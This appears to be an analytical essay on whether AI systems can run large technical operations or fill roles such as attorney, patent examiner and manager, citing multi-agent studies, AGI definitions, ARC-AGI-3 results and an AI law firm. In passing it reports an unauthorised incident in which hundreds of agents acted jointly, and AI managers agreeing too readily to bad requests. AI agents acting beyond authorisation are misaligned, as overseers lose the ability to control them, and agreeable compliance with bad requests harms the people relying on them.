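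*Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* argues against the view that running companies is mostly a matter of contacts and nerve. Byrnes points out that puppies can also befriend and scare people, but no puppy has made a hundred billion dollars by founding a company. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the job takes no skill, but it leaves open how much skill it takes and of what kind.

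A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that an AI would have to run a company to count as AGI. The commenter may well be right, but this doesn't affect the argument, in which running a large operation is a sign of high ability, not a requirement for it.

### Does coordination come with everything else?

The conclusion depends heavily on the sixth premise, that the abilities needed to run an operation are also useful for most other hard work. Knight Lee gives a reason to doubt this in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (2024). Developers can find out fairly quickly whether an engineering design works, but may have to wait years to learn whether a strategy was wise, so training should improve an AI's engineering sooner than its strategy. A reader objected that people mostly learn strategy from stories of others' successes and failures, which AI can read too. Lee replied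 that such stories are a poor sample, because people prefer to repeat the surprising ones and leave out awkward details.

The evidence since then mostly supports Lee. Models have become very good at programming, where tests quickly show whether the work is right, but their judgement was still weak in contract negotiation and in METR's November tests. Ngo made a related point in 2021, that AIs far from general had already solved some of the field's "grand challenges". An AI that is brilliant at engineering but bad at planning is therefore quite possible. It is harder to imagine an AI that can run the oven project but is hopeless at everything else, because it would have to judge the work of a hundred specialists.

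Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the ability to act on the world in pursuit of a goal comes in degrees. Ngo thought that a system could have a little of it, and that science needed much less of it than being a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the underlying equipment. He argued that a 16th-century society would have found making a single mRNA vaccine about as hard as making a hundred million. On that view, a system that could properly coordinate a small project would already have most of what it needs for a large one.

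Ngo imagined an agent that could run scientific experiments well for hours or days, but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained its long-term memory. The steady growth of METR's time horizons looks more like this scenario than a sudden jump. But METR's original tasks involve no other agents, so the trend doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which coordination suddenly improves.

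### No single person can do it either

The best objection to the high bar is that no single person meets it. The head of an aircraft company, for example, probably can't judge a weld on a turbine blade. A company spreads the abilities in the first four premises over many people and supports them with procedures. An inspector judges the weld, the rules forbid assembly until she signs off, and departments meet weekly to catch conflicts. Many fairly ordinary AI agents with good procedures might be able to do the same.

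This is right about individuals, and Byrnes's comparison allows for it because he writes about groups of people and groups of AIs. The conclusion therefore has to be about the group, whose members together need all the abilities, though no single agent does.

It is less clear that procedures can make up for abilities the group lacks. Yudkowsky asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His own answer was that reality is complicated, so a rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of rules, while someone who understands the situation can work out what to do. In his view, organisations write rules because they don't trust their staff to reason honestly about the goal.

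Jaan Tallinn, who joined the discussion later, viewed rules more favourably. He thought people rightly prefer colleagues who follow rules, because such colleagues are easier to predict, and accept some loss of competence in return. This explains why a company of brilliant people would still have procedures, but not who would write them. A rule requiring the steam team to consult the camera team before moving a vent would have prevented the fogged lens, but only someone who had realised that steam affects cameras could have written it. The next conflict will probably involve two parts that no existing rule mentions.

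Groups of AI agents are also weak at catching their own mistakes, because copies of one model tend to make the same ones, as Anthropic found when it gave its AI shopkeeper an AI boss. A company's checks work partly because the inspector and the welder make different mistakes. A developer can reduce the problem by mixing models, though models from different companies also share some errors.

The answer to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. It shows that the group still needs somebody who can foresee interactions and repair the plan, so a group made up entirely of AI would need at least one highly capable member. It doesn't show that the other ninety-nine members have to be especially capable, or that the hundredth has to be a machine.

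Ngo relied on this last possibility when he argued that AI's effects would show few sudden thresholds, because people would fill the gaps it left. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen before AGI. He expected industries in which people did most of the work and AI did one thing, but no "whole new things" that depended on many different feats beyond human reach. If a person can supply the rare judgement, AI could do most of the work in a large operation well before it could run one alone.

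### Counting the connections

Good organisation can make the planner's job much smaller. Among n workers there are

n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so a hundred workers have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Now put them in ten teams of ten and let only the team leads talk to one another. Each team has 45 pairs, or 450 in all, and the ten leads add 45, for a total of 495. With a thousand workers, the company can add another layer, in which the leads form groups of ten and the heads of those groups talk to one another.

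| Workers | Pairs if everyone talks to everyone | Pairs if people talk only in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |

When workers are divided into groups, the number of connections grows roughly in proportion to their number. In the hundred-person project, even a team lead deals with only 18 people, nine in the team and nine other leads. An agent with a limited memory could manage that.

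The drawback of this saving is that a camera engineer who needs to tell a steam engineer something now has to go through both leads. If each of the three handovers preserves the important detail 90% of the time, the detail arrives intact about 73% of the time.

Teams also help only if they group people who need to agree with each other. Suppose that 400 of the 4,950 pairs need to agree on something, such as where the vent and the camera go. A good division might put 360 of those pairs inside teams and leave 40 for the leads to settle. If the company assigned people to teams at random, any two people would have a one in eleven chance of being in the same team. About 36 of the 400 pairs would then be inside teams, and the leads would have to settle about 364, roughly nine times as many as with the good division, although the organisation chart would have 495 connections in both cases.

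There are more than 10^85 ways to split a hundred people into ten teams of ten, so a planner can't find a good one by trying them all. The planner has to know which parts of the product affect one another, which is the ability in the third premise. Often the planner can reuse an earlier division of the work. An ordinary oven project, for example, can probably use the same teams as the last one, because people have been building ovens for a long time. Planning is harder when the product is so new that nobody has divided up the work before.

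The three roles differ a lot in how much coordination they need. Patent applications usually have little to do with each other, so a patent office can give them to separate examiners or agents with hardly any coordination. A large lawsuit is in between. Fifty agents could read a million emails in parallel, but the strategy, the witness interviews and the settlement offer all have to fit together. Management needs the most coordination, because running even one department means dealing with dependencies all day.

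### When more agents help

Every extra agent needs a briefing, and somebody has to check its work. Suppose that a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, the rest divides evenly among n agents, and each agent adds a fixed amount c of coordination. Compared with one worker who needs no coordination, the time taken is

T(n) = s + (1 − s)/n + cn

If s is 40% and c is 2%, five or six agents take 62% of the time one worker would need alone. Ten agents take 66%, and thirty take 102%.

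Experiments have shown the same kind of trade-off. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately. In the other three, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the work as equals, or did both. They tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks, with the same tools and computing budgets.

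Teams with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to split into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to help little or make results worse on tasks a single agent could already complete about 45% of the time.

The coordinator helped partly by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when they had a coordinator. This supports the second premise, about judging specialists' work, although a factor of 4.4 is still high. Because the budgets were fixed, the results show more about efficiency than about what a company could achieve by spending more. The models are also from 2025, and a stronger coordinator might catch more mistakes.

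An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), examined records of popular multi-agent systems at work and sorted their failures into 14 types. Some came from the system's design, as when agents ignored their assigned roles or lost the history of the conversation. Others occurred when agents withheld information from each other, ignored each other's input, or guessed when they should have asked. Agents also stopped too early or approved work without checking it properly.

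Many of these failures also happen in badly run offices, and Cemri and colleagues argue that even highly capable members can fail in a badly designed organisation. This supports the objection that firms rely on structure, because it suggests that the same agents could perform better with better structure. But improving the instructions and the organisation removed only some of the failures.

Developers can also train a model to coordinate. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to split a difficult research question into parts and hand them to copies of itself. Each copy has only the information in its brief, and the main agent receives only the copy's report, much as a director sees a department's summary but not its working papers.

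The researchers designed the exchange around this limit. The main agent has to write each brief as if to a new colleague, explaining why the task matters, what the investigation has established and which ideas it has ruled out. When a brief contained only an instruction, the copies tended to search aimlessly or repeat work. The copies must cite a source for every important finding so the main agent can check it. The main agent alone decides which explanation to pursue, which of two conflicting reports to believe and when to stop.

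Human writing seldom shows this kind of coordination explicitly, so Lan and colleagues had AI models produce examples by following these rules. They kept a main agent's work only if it ended in the right answer, and trained the small model on the results. On BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the small model's score rose from 43.4 to 68.1, higher than the 65.8 scored by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a much better-known model.

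That is decent evidence that a system doesn't have to be very capable to delegate. It is weaker evidence about what delegation itself contributes, because the small model's starting score came from a version that had no way to manage its limited memory. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size, scored 67.9, and Lan and colleagues list its developer among the teams that trim a model's memory by simpler methods. They also describe their own method more as one model managing its memory than as a true team.

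*SearchSwarm*'s success at web research may not carry over to the camera-oven project because of how it was trained. In a reply to readers of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers an AI that has to run a restaurant. He thinks people who expect language models to become AGI would prepare it by collecting emails and files from many successful restaurants, or by building a simulated one for practice, whereas a human owner would simply work out what to do. *SearchSwarm* relies on the same kind of preparation. This works for web research because questions with known answers are easy to collect, but nobody has thousands of finished camera-oven projects with the right decisions marked.

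Some parts of delegation don't come up in web research. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegating also means matching tasks to abilities, monitoring progress, adjusting the plan and settling who is responsible for the result. They warn that an agent trained to be agreeable may not challenge a bad request. In a long chain of such agents, each passes a small misunderstanding on to the next. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it. Still, the danger is plausible given how readily AI managers have agreed to things.

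Two of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues list are especially useful for judging how far to trust a team of agents: how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

### What people still did in 2026

The port of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, did well on both. Porting a program means rebuilding it in a new form, such as another programming language, without changing what it does. In 2026, AI agents ported 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days. One engineer supervised them as they worked through about 50 workflows (planned sequences of agent work). The agents ported nearly 49,000 lines a day, too many for one engineer to have read carefully, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic checks.

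This result should surprise anyone who thought large technical operations were far beyond current AI. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of industries where humans do most of the work and AI does one thing, because here AI did nearly everything and the human supplied the rest.

But few large jobs suit a team of agents as well as this port does. The new program has to do what the old one does, so anyone can run both and compare the results. If the port fails, the old version still works. The existing files also show one way to divide the work, because Bun's original programmers had already decided how its parts fit together. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge job once somebody has found a good way to divide it, but only weak evidence that they could find one for a new product.

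Research is a harder case, since nobody has the finished result to copy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs outside confirmation. Even if it is accurate, leading a quarter of the separate pieces of work, however well, is different from deciding which pieces the company should do and how they fit together.

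In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that "people still set our research priorities". People therefore do much of the planner's work before the system starts, by choosing the question and making it well defined.

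Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If people had to intervene as often in October, when the agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of all such tasks without help.

METR found that hundreds of agents had acted jointly in an unauthorised incident in July 2026, so agents don't always need a person to bring them together. But in the port and in the two laboratories' research, people kept part of the planner's job by supervising, setting priorities or rescuing work that had gone wrong. None of the three cases shows how much worse the results would have been without that help. A better test of the high bar would be to give a team of agents a new product to design, let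 them divide the work themselves, and change an important requirement halfway through.

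## Does a whole role need general intelligence?

Running a large technical operation may take a system that is very capable at most things, but few people have a job that large. Forecasters disagree about whether an ordinary professional role also requires such a system. If it does, no system will be able to do all of an attorney's, examiner's or manager's work before general AI exists, and one system might then be able to do all three jobs. If it doesn't, developers could automate each role separately with narrow systems, starting with the role that has the best data.

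### Problems that need all of intelligence

Some AI researchers call a problem AI-complete if solving it would mean solving intelligence as a whole. The name is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Many timetabling problems are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists prove this by showing how to translate one problem into another.

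A similar proof for a job would have to show how to turn any other intellectual problem into a piece of that job. Patent examination comes fairly close, because people can apply for patents in almost any technology. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new battery design would work. She could file a patent application for it, and the examiner would have to decide whether the description would let a skilled person build the battery. An examiner who always decided correctly could answer hard questions in every field of engineering.

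No real examiner could do that, and the patent office doesn't require it. The proof applies to a perfect examiner, but a system only has to meet the accepted standard to automate the role. The same is true for attorneys and managers. Calling a job AI-complete therefore expresses a suspicion that it is very hard, and the mathematical term makes that suspicion sound better founded than it is.

### Chess, translation and driving

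In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

The economist Daniel Susskind and his father Richard, who writes about the future of law, use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that machines must work as people do to perform as well. They are right that a strong chess machine needn't have the judgement and feel for the position that strong human players rely on. But pointing out the fallacy removes only one argument for general AI, and doesn't supply a narrow method for a manager's tasks, such as calming down two department heads.

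Translation is a less clear case. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a child's toy box. To see that "pen" means an enclosure, a translator has to know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a machine all the everyday facts it would need, so fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. Later programs translated usefully for years with little more than statistics about which words go together. Language models now handle sentences like his well, using everyday facts they learned from text. Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that excellent translation requires such knowledge, but wrong that a machine couldn't have it.

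The engineer Eric Drexler pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that translation is a bounded task, with text as input and output, even if knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology improves the result. A job can therefore require broad knowledge without requiring a system that does many kinds of work.

It is still unclear whether driving requires general intelligence. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post, listed driving with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among the things machines could do without it. That was premature, since driverless taxis didn't reach the public until years later and still don't go everywhere. Elon Musk wrote in 2021 that general self-driving would require solving a large part of real-world AI.

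This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a particular task needs general AI. It is much weaker evidence about roles, because chess and translation are single tasks with fairly clear results. People have also been too confident in narrow systems. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans.

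### Rare cases

A better argument for general AI is that jobs are not always routine. Most of the baker's dispute over her oven is ordinary contract law, but the case might depend on whether her text message to the salesman was a joke, how a thermostat behaves after a power cut, or why her only witness has stopped answering the phone. None of these questions is especially hard for an adult, but nobody could have listed them in advance, and each requires different knowledge.

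Some arithmetic shows why this is awkward for a system that has to learn each kind of problem separately. Suppose that an attorney could meet a million kinds of problem, and that the most common kind comes up twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. (Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern, but there is no measurement of it for legal problems.) A system that has learned the K most common kinds can then handle this share of the problems that come up:

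H(K) / H(1,000,000), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

| Kinds of problem learned | Share of problems covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each further 16 percentage points takes ten times as many lessons. The lessons also get harder to find, because the remaining kinds of problem are the rarest. A system that could work out an unfamiliar problem from general knowledge wouldn't need those lessons.

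Human professionals don't cover the whole range either. If the oven dispute raises a tax problem, a sensible attorney calls a tax attorney. A narrow system could likewise do the routine work and pass on the rest. This is a reasonable plan for a law firm, but it doesn't automate the role if the rest goes to a person. It also only works if the system recognises which cases are unusual. Language models that pick a legal holding when none of the options is right are bad at this, and a system that takes the baker's joke literally has no signal that it should pass the case on.

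The argument from rare cases is also weaker than it first seems. Handling the joke, the thermostat and the silent witness requires broad ordinary knowledge and some ability to reason with it. That was a serious obstacle when every AI system was specialized, but language models now have most of the knowledge, and the remaining obstacle is using it at the right moment.

### Jobs with too few examples

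Richard Ngo, who debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on what it takes to run a company, made a related argument about training data in 2020. He distinguished two ways to build a capable AI. Developers can train it on the task it will do, as DeepMind did with Go, or train it on other tasks and rely on it to generalise, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models learned to predict text and could then do language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for.

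Training an AI directly on a job takes a great deal of data. The trial-and-error methods behind game-playing AI often need billions of steps, even for tasks much simpler than running a company. There are few chief executives to learn from, and each of their decisions depends on the company's industry, culture, competitors and government, which nobody could simulate well. Ngo therefore expected that AI capable of the job would come from systems that had learned to plan, and to learn quickly, on quite different tasks. Human chief executives also developed these abilities on other tasks, through evolution and childhood.

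Ngo didn't apply this to every profession. He thought direct training might automate most tasks in law, medicine and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. Under his argument, the three roles therefore differ according to the data available for training. Patent offices have published an enormous number of decisions with the reasons for them. Lawyers have produced plenty of documents, but client interviews and settlement talks are confidential and mostly leave no transcript.

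Management is closest to Ngo's example of the chief executive, though the shortage of training data is probably milder. There are far more middle managers, and their companies already store their emails, chats and calendars. But these records can't show what would have happened if a manager had chosen differently. For example, they may show that a department did badly after its manager fired a tester, but not how it would have done if the tester had stayed.

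Anthropic's shopkeeping experiments offer a small test of Ngo's view. The agents ran on general-purpose Claude models and could find suppliers, advertise jobs and interview applicants. When they failed, it was mostly because they were too lenient or lost track of things, and rarely because they knew nothing about shops. A good deal of competence had carried over from elsewhere, as Ngo would expect. But some of the biggest improvements came from giving the agent tools and procedures for that job, which is closer to the approach he thought would fall short.

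Ngo's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that automating managers' work requires general AI. A system whose skills carry over from other work into management has to be good at learning, but not at everything people can do.

### Many bounded services

Drexler argued that developers could cover the whole range of useful work without building one general agent, though Ngo was sceptical. Drexler pictured AI as a set of services that each do a bounded task. Complicated services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. For the oven dispute, one service might read the emails, another search for precedents, a third draft the motions, a fourth watch the deadlines and a fifth assign the work. If a case needs a service that doesn't exist yet, another service develops it.

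That last service makes the picture plausible, but it also makes the collection general in the usual sense. Unlike a fixed set of tools for oven disputes, a collection that can produce a new tool whenever a case needs one can quickly learn tasks across most kinds of work. Drexler accepts this. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, "does the work of the G in AGI". His later update, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. So Drexler and the people who think roles need general AI may agree about which abilities have to exist, but they disagree about whether one agent has to have them all.

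Whether specialists can replace a generalist depends on how well they combine. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* has an invented example that makes the point with numbers. Give each system a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiply the scores to get its power. Suppose that these three systems take equal effort to build:

| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
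| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the best value, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. If it were paired with a second specialist scoring 5, 100 and 5, and each contributed its strength perfectly, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, giving a power of 50,000. If they worked together badly, the pair might score only 21, 21 and 5, giving a power of 2,205, which is less than one specialist has alone.

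In the oven dispute, the service that reads the emails might find one in which the supplier complains about a bad batch of thermostats. The email matters to the research, the drafting and the settlement, but if the service files it under "parts", the other services never receive it. This is a smaller version of the camera oven's coordination problem. An attorney who reads the file herself has all three uses in mind.

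The researcher Wei Dai raised another objection in a comment on the same post. He argued that people became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution had produced any creature specialised in either, so building a generalist and letting it specialise can't be a bad method. This is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because evolution couldn't produce a specialist for a profession that didn't exist yet, while a software company can design one for a profession that already does.

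*Myth* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that predicts a vast supply of cheap robot labour, makes a much simpler argument for narrow systems. It argues that a collection of them with robot bodies can do all the tasks that make up paid work. Its examples, which include folding laundry, welding, playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, show convincingly that a system can be superhuman at one task and useless at others. But none of them involves deciding which task to do next, which is a large part of a manager's job and a fair part of an attorney's.

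Drexler thought there was little pressure to give strategic decisions to AI, because the stakes are high, speed matters less and a person can evaluate the AI's advice. An oven company run this way would have excellent AI services for planning and monitoring, and a human manager would choose between their recommendations.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best working example of a narrow system that does a job. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and its published crash data suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. The software can do this even though it can't draft a letter or plan a holiday.

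Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, and staff at remote centres can help a car that doesn't know what to do. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that there was more human involvement than people might expect, though he didn't know the full extent. He suggested that instead of removing the person, companies had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". If the cars need such help routinely, the taxi driver's role isn't yet fully automated, even in those areas.

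The limits also help the company cope with rare cases. Within a fixed area it can find many of the odd junctions in advance, and it can stop the service in weather that the cars can't handle. Similarly, a patent office could give a system only applications about ovens, and a legal service could accept only uncontested divorces.

A system like that could be very useful, but it would do less than the original job. The baker hired an attorney to handle whatever the dispute came to involve. A manager's job is even harder to limit, because much of it is work that falls outside everyone else's job. Ride-hailing companies automated the supervision of drivers only after turning the drivers' work into short, identical tasks.

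### Broad training and specialised work

Developers now often build specialised tools by narrowing broadly trained models. Both sides of this argument still tend to treat narrow and general AI as separate products, which was more realistic in 2019. The small patent-search agent that nearly matched its much larger teacher model began as a general language model, and a law firm's research tool is usually a general model with a legal database attached. So even where a job needs only bounded tasks, the system that does them may contain a great deal of knowledge about other subjects.

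Generality also seems to come in degrees. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale that starts at "emerging" AGI, which is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A higher level, "competent" AGI, is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and there are further levels above that. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the researchers rate current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent", although the same systems perform at expert level on programming tasks that take several hours.

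Some AI safety researchers think this gradual picture is wrong and that generality is all or nothing. They compare it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough memory. A computer either has this property or lacks it, and they argue that a mind likewise either can form new concepts about anything and plan with them, or can't. If they are right, a system might do well on every professional benchmark and still fail the first time a job required a truly new idea.

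One weakness of the comparison is that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Extremely simple machines meet it, and the machines that do differ enormously in usefulness. An all-or-nothing test would also have to score GPT-4 zero for generality, the same as a pocket calculator, which is hard to accept when GPT-4 could pass the bar exam and write a passable sonnet. The evidence so far fits better with generality being a matter of degree, though it would be hard to rule out a threshold that no system has reached.

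### Two definitions, three roles

If generality comes in degrees, whether a role needs general intelligence depends on how much generality, and what kind, counts as general intelligence. Two definitions that researchers have tried to turn into tests lead to different answers.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The table shows the paper's scores for each ability, out of 10. The last column, which is not part of the paper's framework, gives a rough idea of where the three roles use each ability.

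| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where the roles use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | All three, especially in unusual cases |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | All three |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Some patents, managers' budgets |
| On-the-spot reasoning, including planning and understanding other minds | 0 | 7 | All three |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All three |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Attorneys in long cases, managers every day |
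| Retrieving memories without making things up | 4 | 4 | All three |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Examiners reading drawings |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Attorneys and managers in conversation |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Court hearings, meetings |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 | |

None of the three roles needs a score of 100. The tests include keeping a musical beat and drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and a patent examiner needs neither skill. A score of 100 also wouldn't guarantee that a system could do the job, because the tests cover what educated people generally know and leave out professional expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

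The total can also mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 scored 57 with no long-term memory storage, but a geometric mean would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system scoring 90 with zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

That zero affects the three roles differently. Most patent applications stand alone, and the file contains the whole history, so an examiner with amnesia could probably still do the job. An attorney can look up some of what she needs in the case file, but she won't find how the baker reacted to the last settlement offer unless somebody wrote it down. A manager depends on months of unrecorded impressions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that using very long contexts to make up for the missing memory can support tasks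 that build on days or weeks of experience. So a system well short of AGI by their definition could be an examiner, but a manager needs one of the abilities that GPT-5 lacked entirely.

Breadth in this sense means covering ten kinds of ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't include coping with conditions unlike any the system has met before. The second definition is about coping with such conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded to test his ideas about intelligence, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

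A patent examiner's job needs relatively little of this. When the rules or the technology change, the office can wait for a few thousand new decisions and retrain its system on them. The extra data makes up for inefficient learning, except on the first few applications in a new field.

An attorney meets new facts in every case, but a system can read those facts without learning a new skill. Attorneys have to learn quickly when a statute has changed and no court has interpreted the new version, or when they appear before an unfamiliar judge. Managers need quick learning most, because every department has its own habits and a new manager has to learn them from a few examples.

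Under both definitions, the manager's job is the furthest from narrow AI, though for different reasons. But the two definitions can rate the same system very differently. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show how the newest models score on breadth. There are recent results on learning new skills, and they changed within months.

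### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game responds, and then plan. The games use no language or specialist knowledge, so wide reading helps little. People can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In June the same model ranked first on RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation, with about half marks. A model could evidently do a fair amount of professional work yet be almost unable to learn an unfamiliar game.

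In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize found that in the second setup, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person in a comparison group of about 500 members of the public. The 37-point gap between the two setups suggests that much of what looks like learning ability is the ability to retain what one has just learned.

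By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The table doesn't list the software used in these runs.

So the best systems learn these games about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When it launched the test, the foundation warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and its reasons are good. The games are small, their rules and goals are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of the head of testing's job at the oven company.

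A researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. That seems right, so people who want to know whether AI can do a job will learn more from testing it on that job.

### Whether a general system could start work at once

Game scores are a poor guide to performance on legal benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on the games, slightly below GPT-6 Astra, but passed about four times as many tasks on Harvey LAB. Even Argon failed most of the tasks. LAB's scoring is strict, and Astra did much better on other legal tests. But a model that can master a new game in fewer moves than most people still usually fails to produce complete legal work on its first attempt.

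People with general intelligence can't do these jobs without training either. Drexler argued more generally that learning is distinct from competence. Even an ideal learning system, which could acquire any skill, wouldn't have a particular skill until it had learned it.

A language model at least starts with more knowledge than a human recruit. It also needs to learn the job only once, because the patent office can then run a thousand copies instead of training each examiner separately. Drexler thought this kind of shared learning made human careers a misleading model for AI.

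How soon a general system could do each job depends on what practice is available. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could train as a patent examiner by working through years of old applications in days, comparing its decisions with those the examiners made. It could learn an attorney's research and drafting in the same way, and could practise negotiation against another model, though a model playing a supplier may concede at different points from a real one.

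An AI learning to manage has to wait for the results of its decisions, so if it needs as many examples as a person, it will also need about as many years, unless copies in many companies pool what they learn. Pooling would teach it a lot about promotions and dismissals in general, but each copy would still have to learn about its own colleagues, such as what the head of testing means by "fine".

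## Why an able system may not replace the person

Even if a system learned all this, including what "fine" means, and could do each of the three jobs to the accepted standard, some attorneys, examiners and managers would still keep their jobs. The reasons range from statutes to the time it takes to check a memo. Better AI would remove only some of these obstacles.

| What keeps a person in the role | Would better AI remove it? |
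|---|---|
| Only licensed people may do the work | No, the legislature or the regulator has to change the rules |
| An official has to sign the decision | No, for the same reason |
| Somebody has to pay for mistakes | Partly, because fewer mistakes make insurance cheaper, but the law decides who is liable |
| Clients or staff want a person | Partly, because a good record may win over people who only doubt the quality |
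| Checking takes nearly as long as doing the work | Yes, but only once the employer trusts the system enough to stop checking |

### England's first AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists Garfield's prices, from £2 for a polite reminder to £50 for the documents that open a claim.

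Garfield's AI system can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and the firm doesn't advise on whether a case is a good one, according to Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services*. A better system might make both limits unnecessary. But under the rules, the firm must also carry insurance, and named solicitors must answer for everything the system produces, even if the model is flawless.

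Garfield's first trial took place on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, sued a hospitality business for £7,000 in unpaid fees, and the business hired solicitors and made a counterclaim. Garfield's work before the trial included the opening letter, the claim, the reply to the counterclaim and four witness statements, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case for three hours. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that Taquidir won and the court dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, which may not include the barrister's fee.

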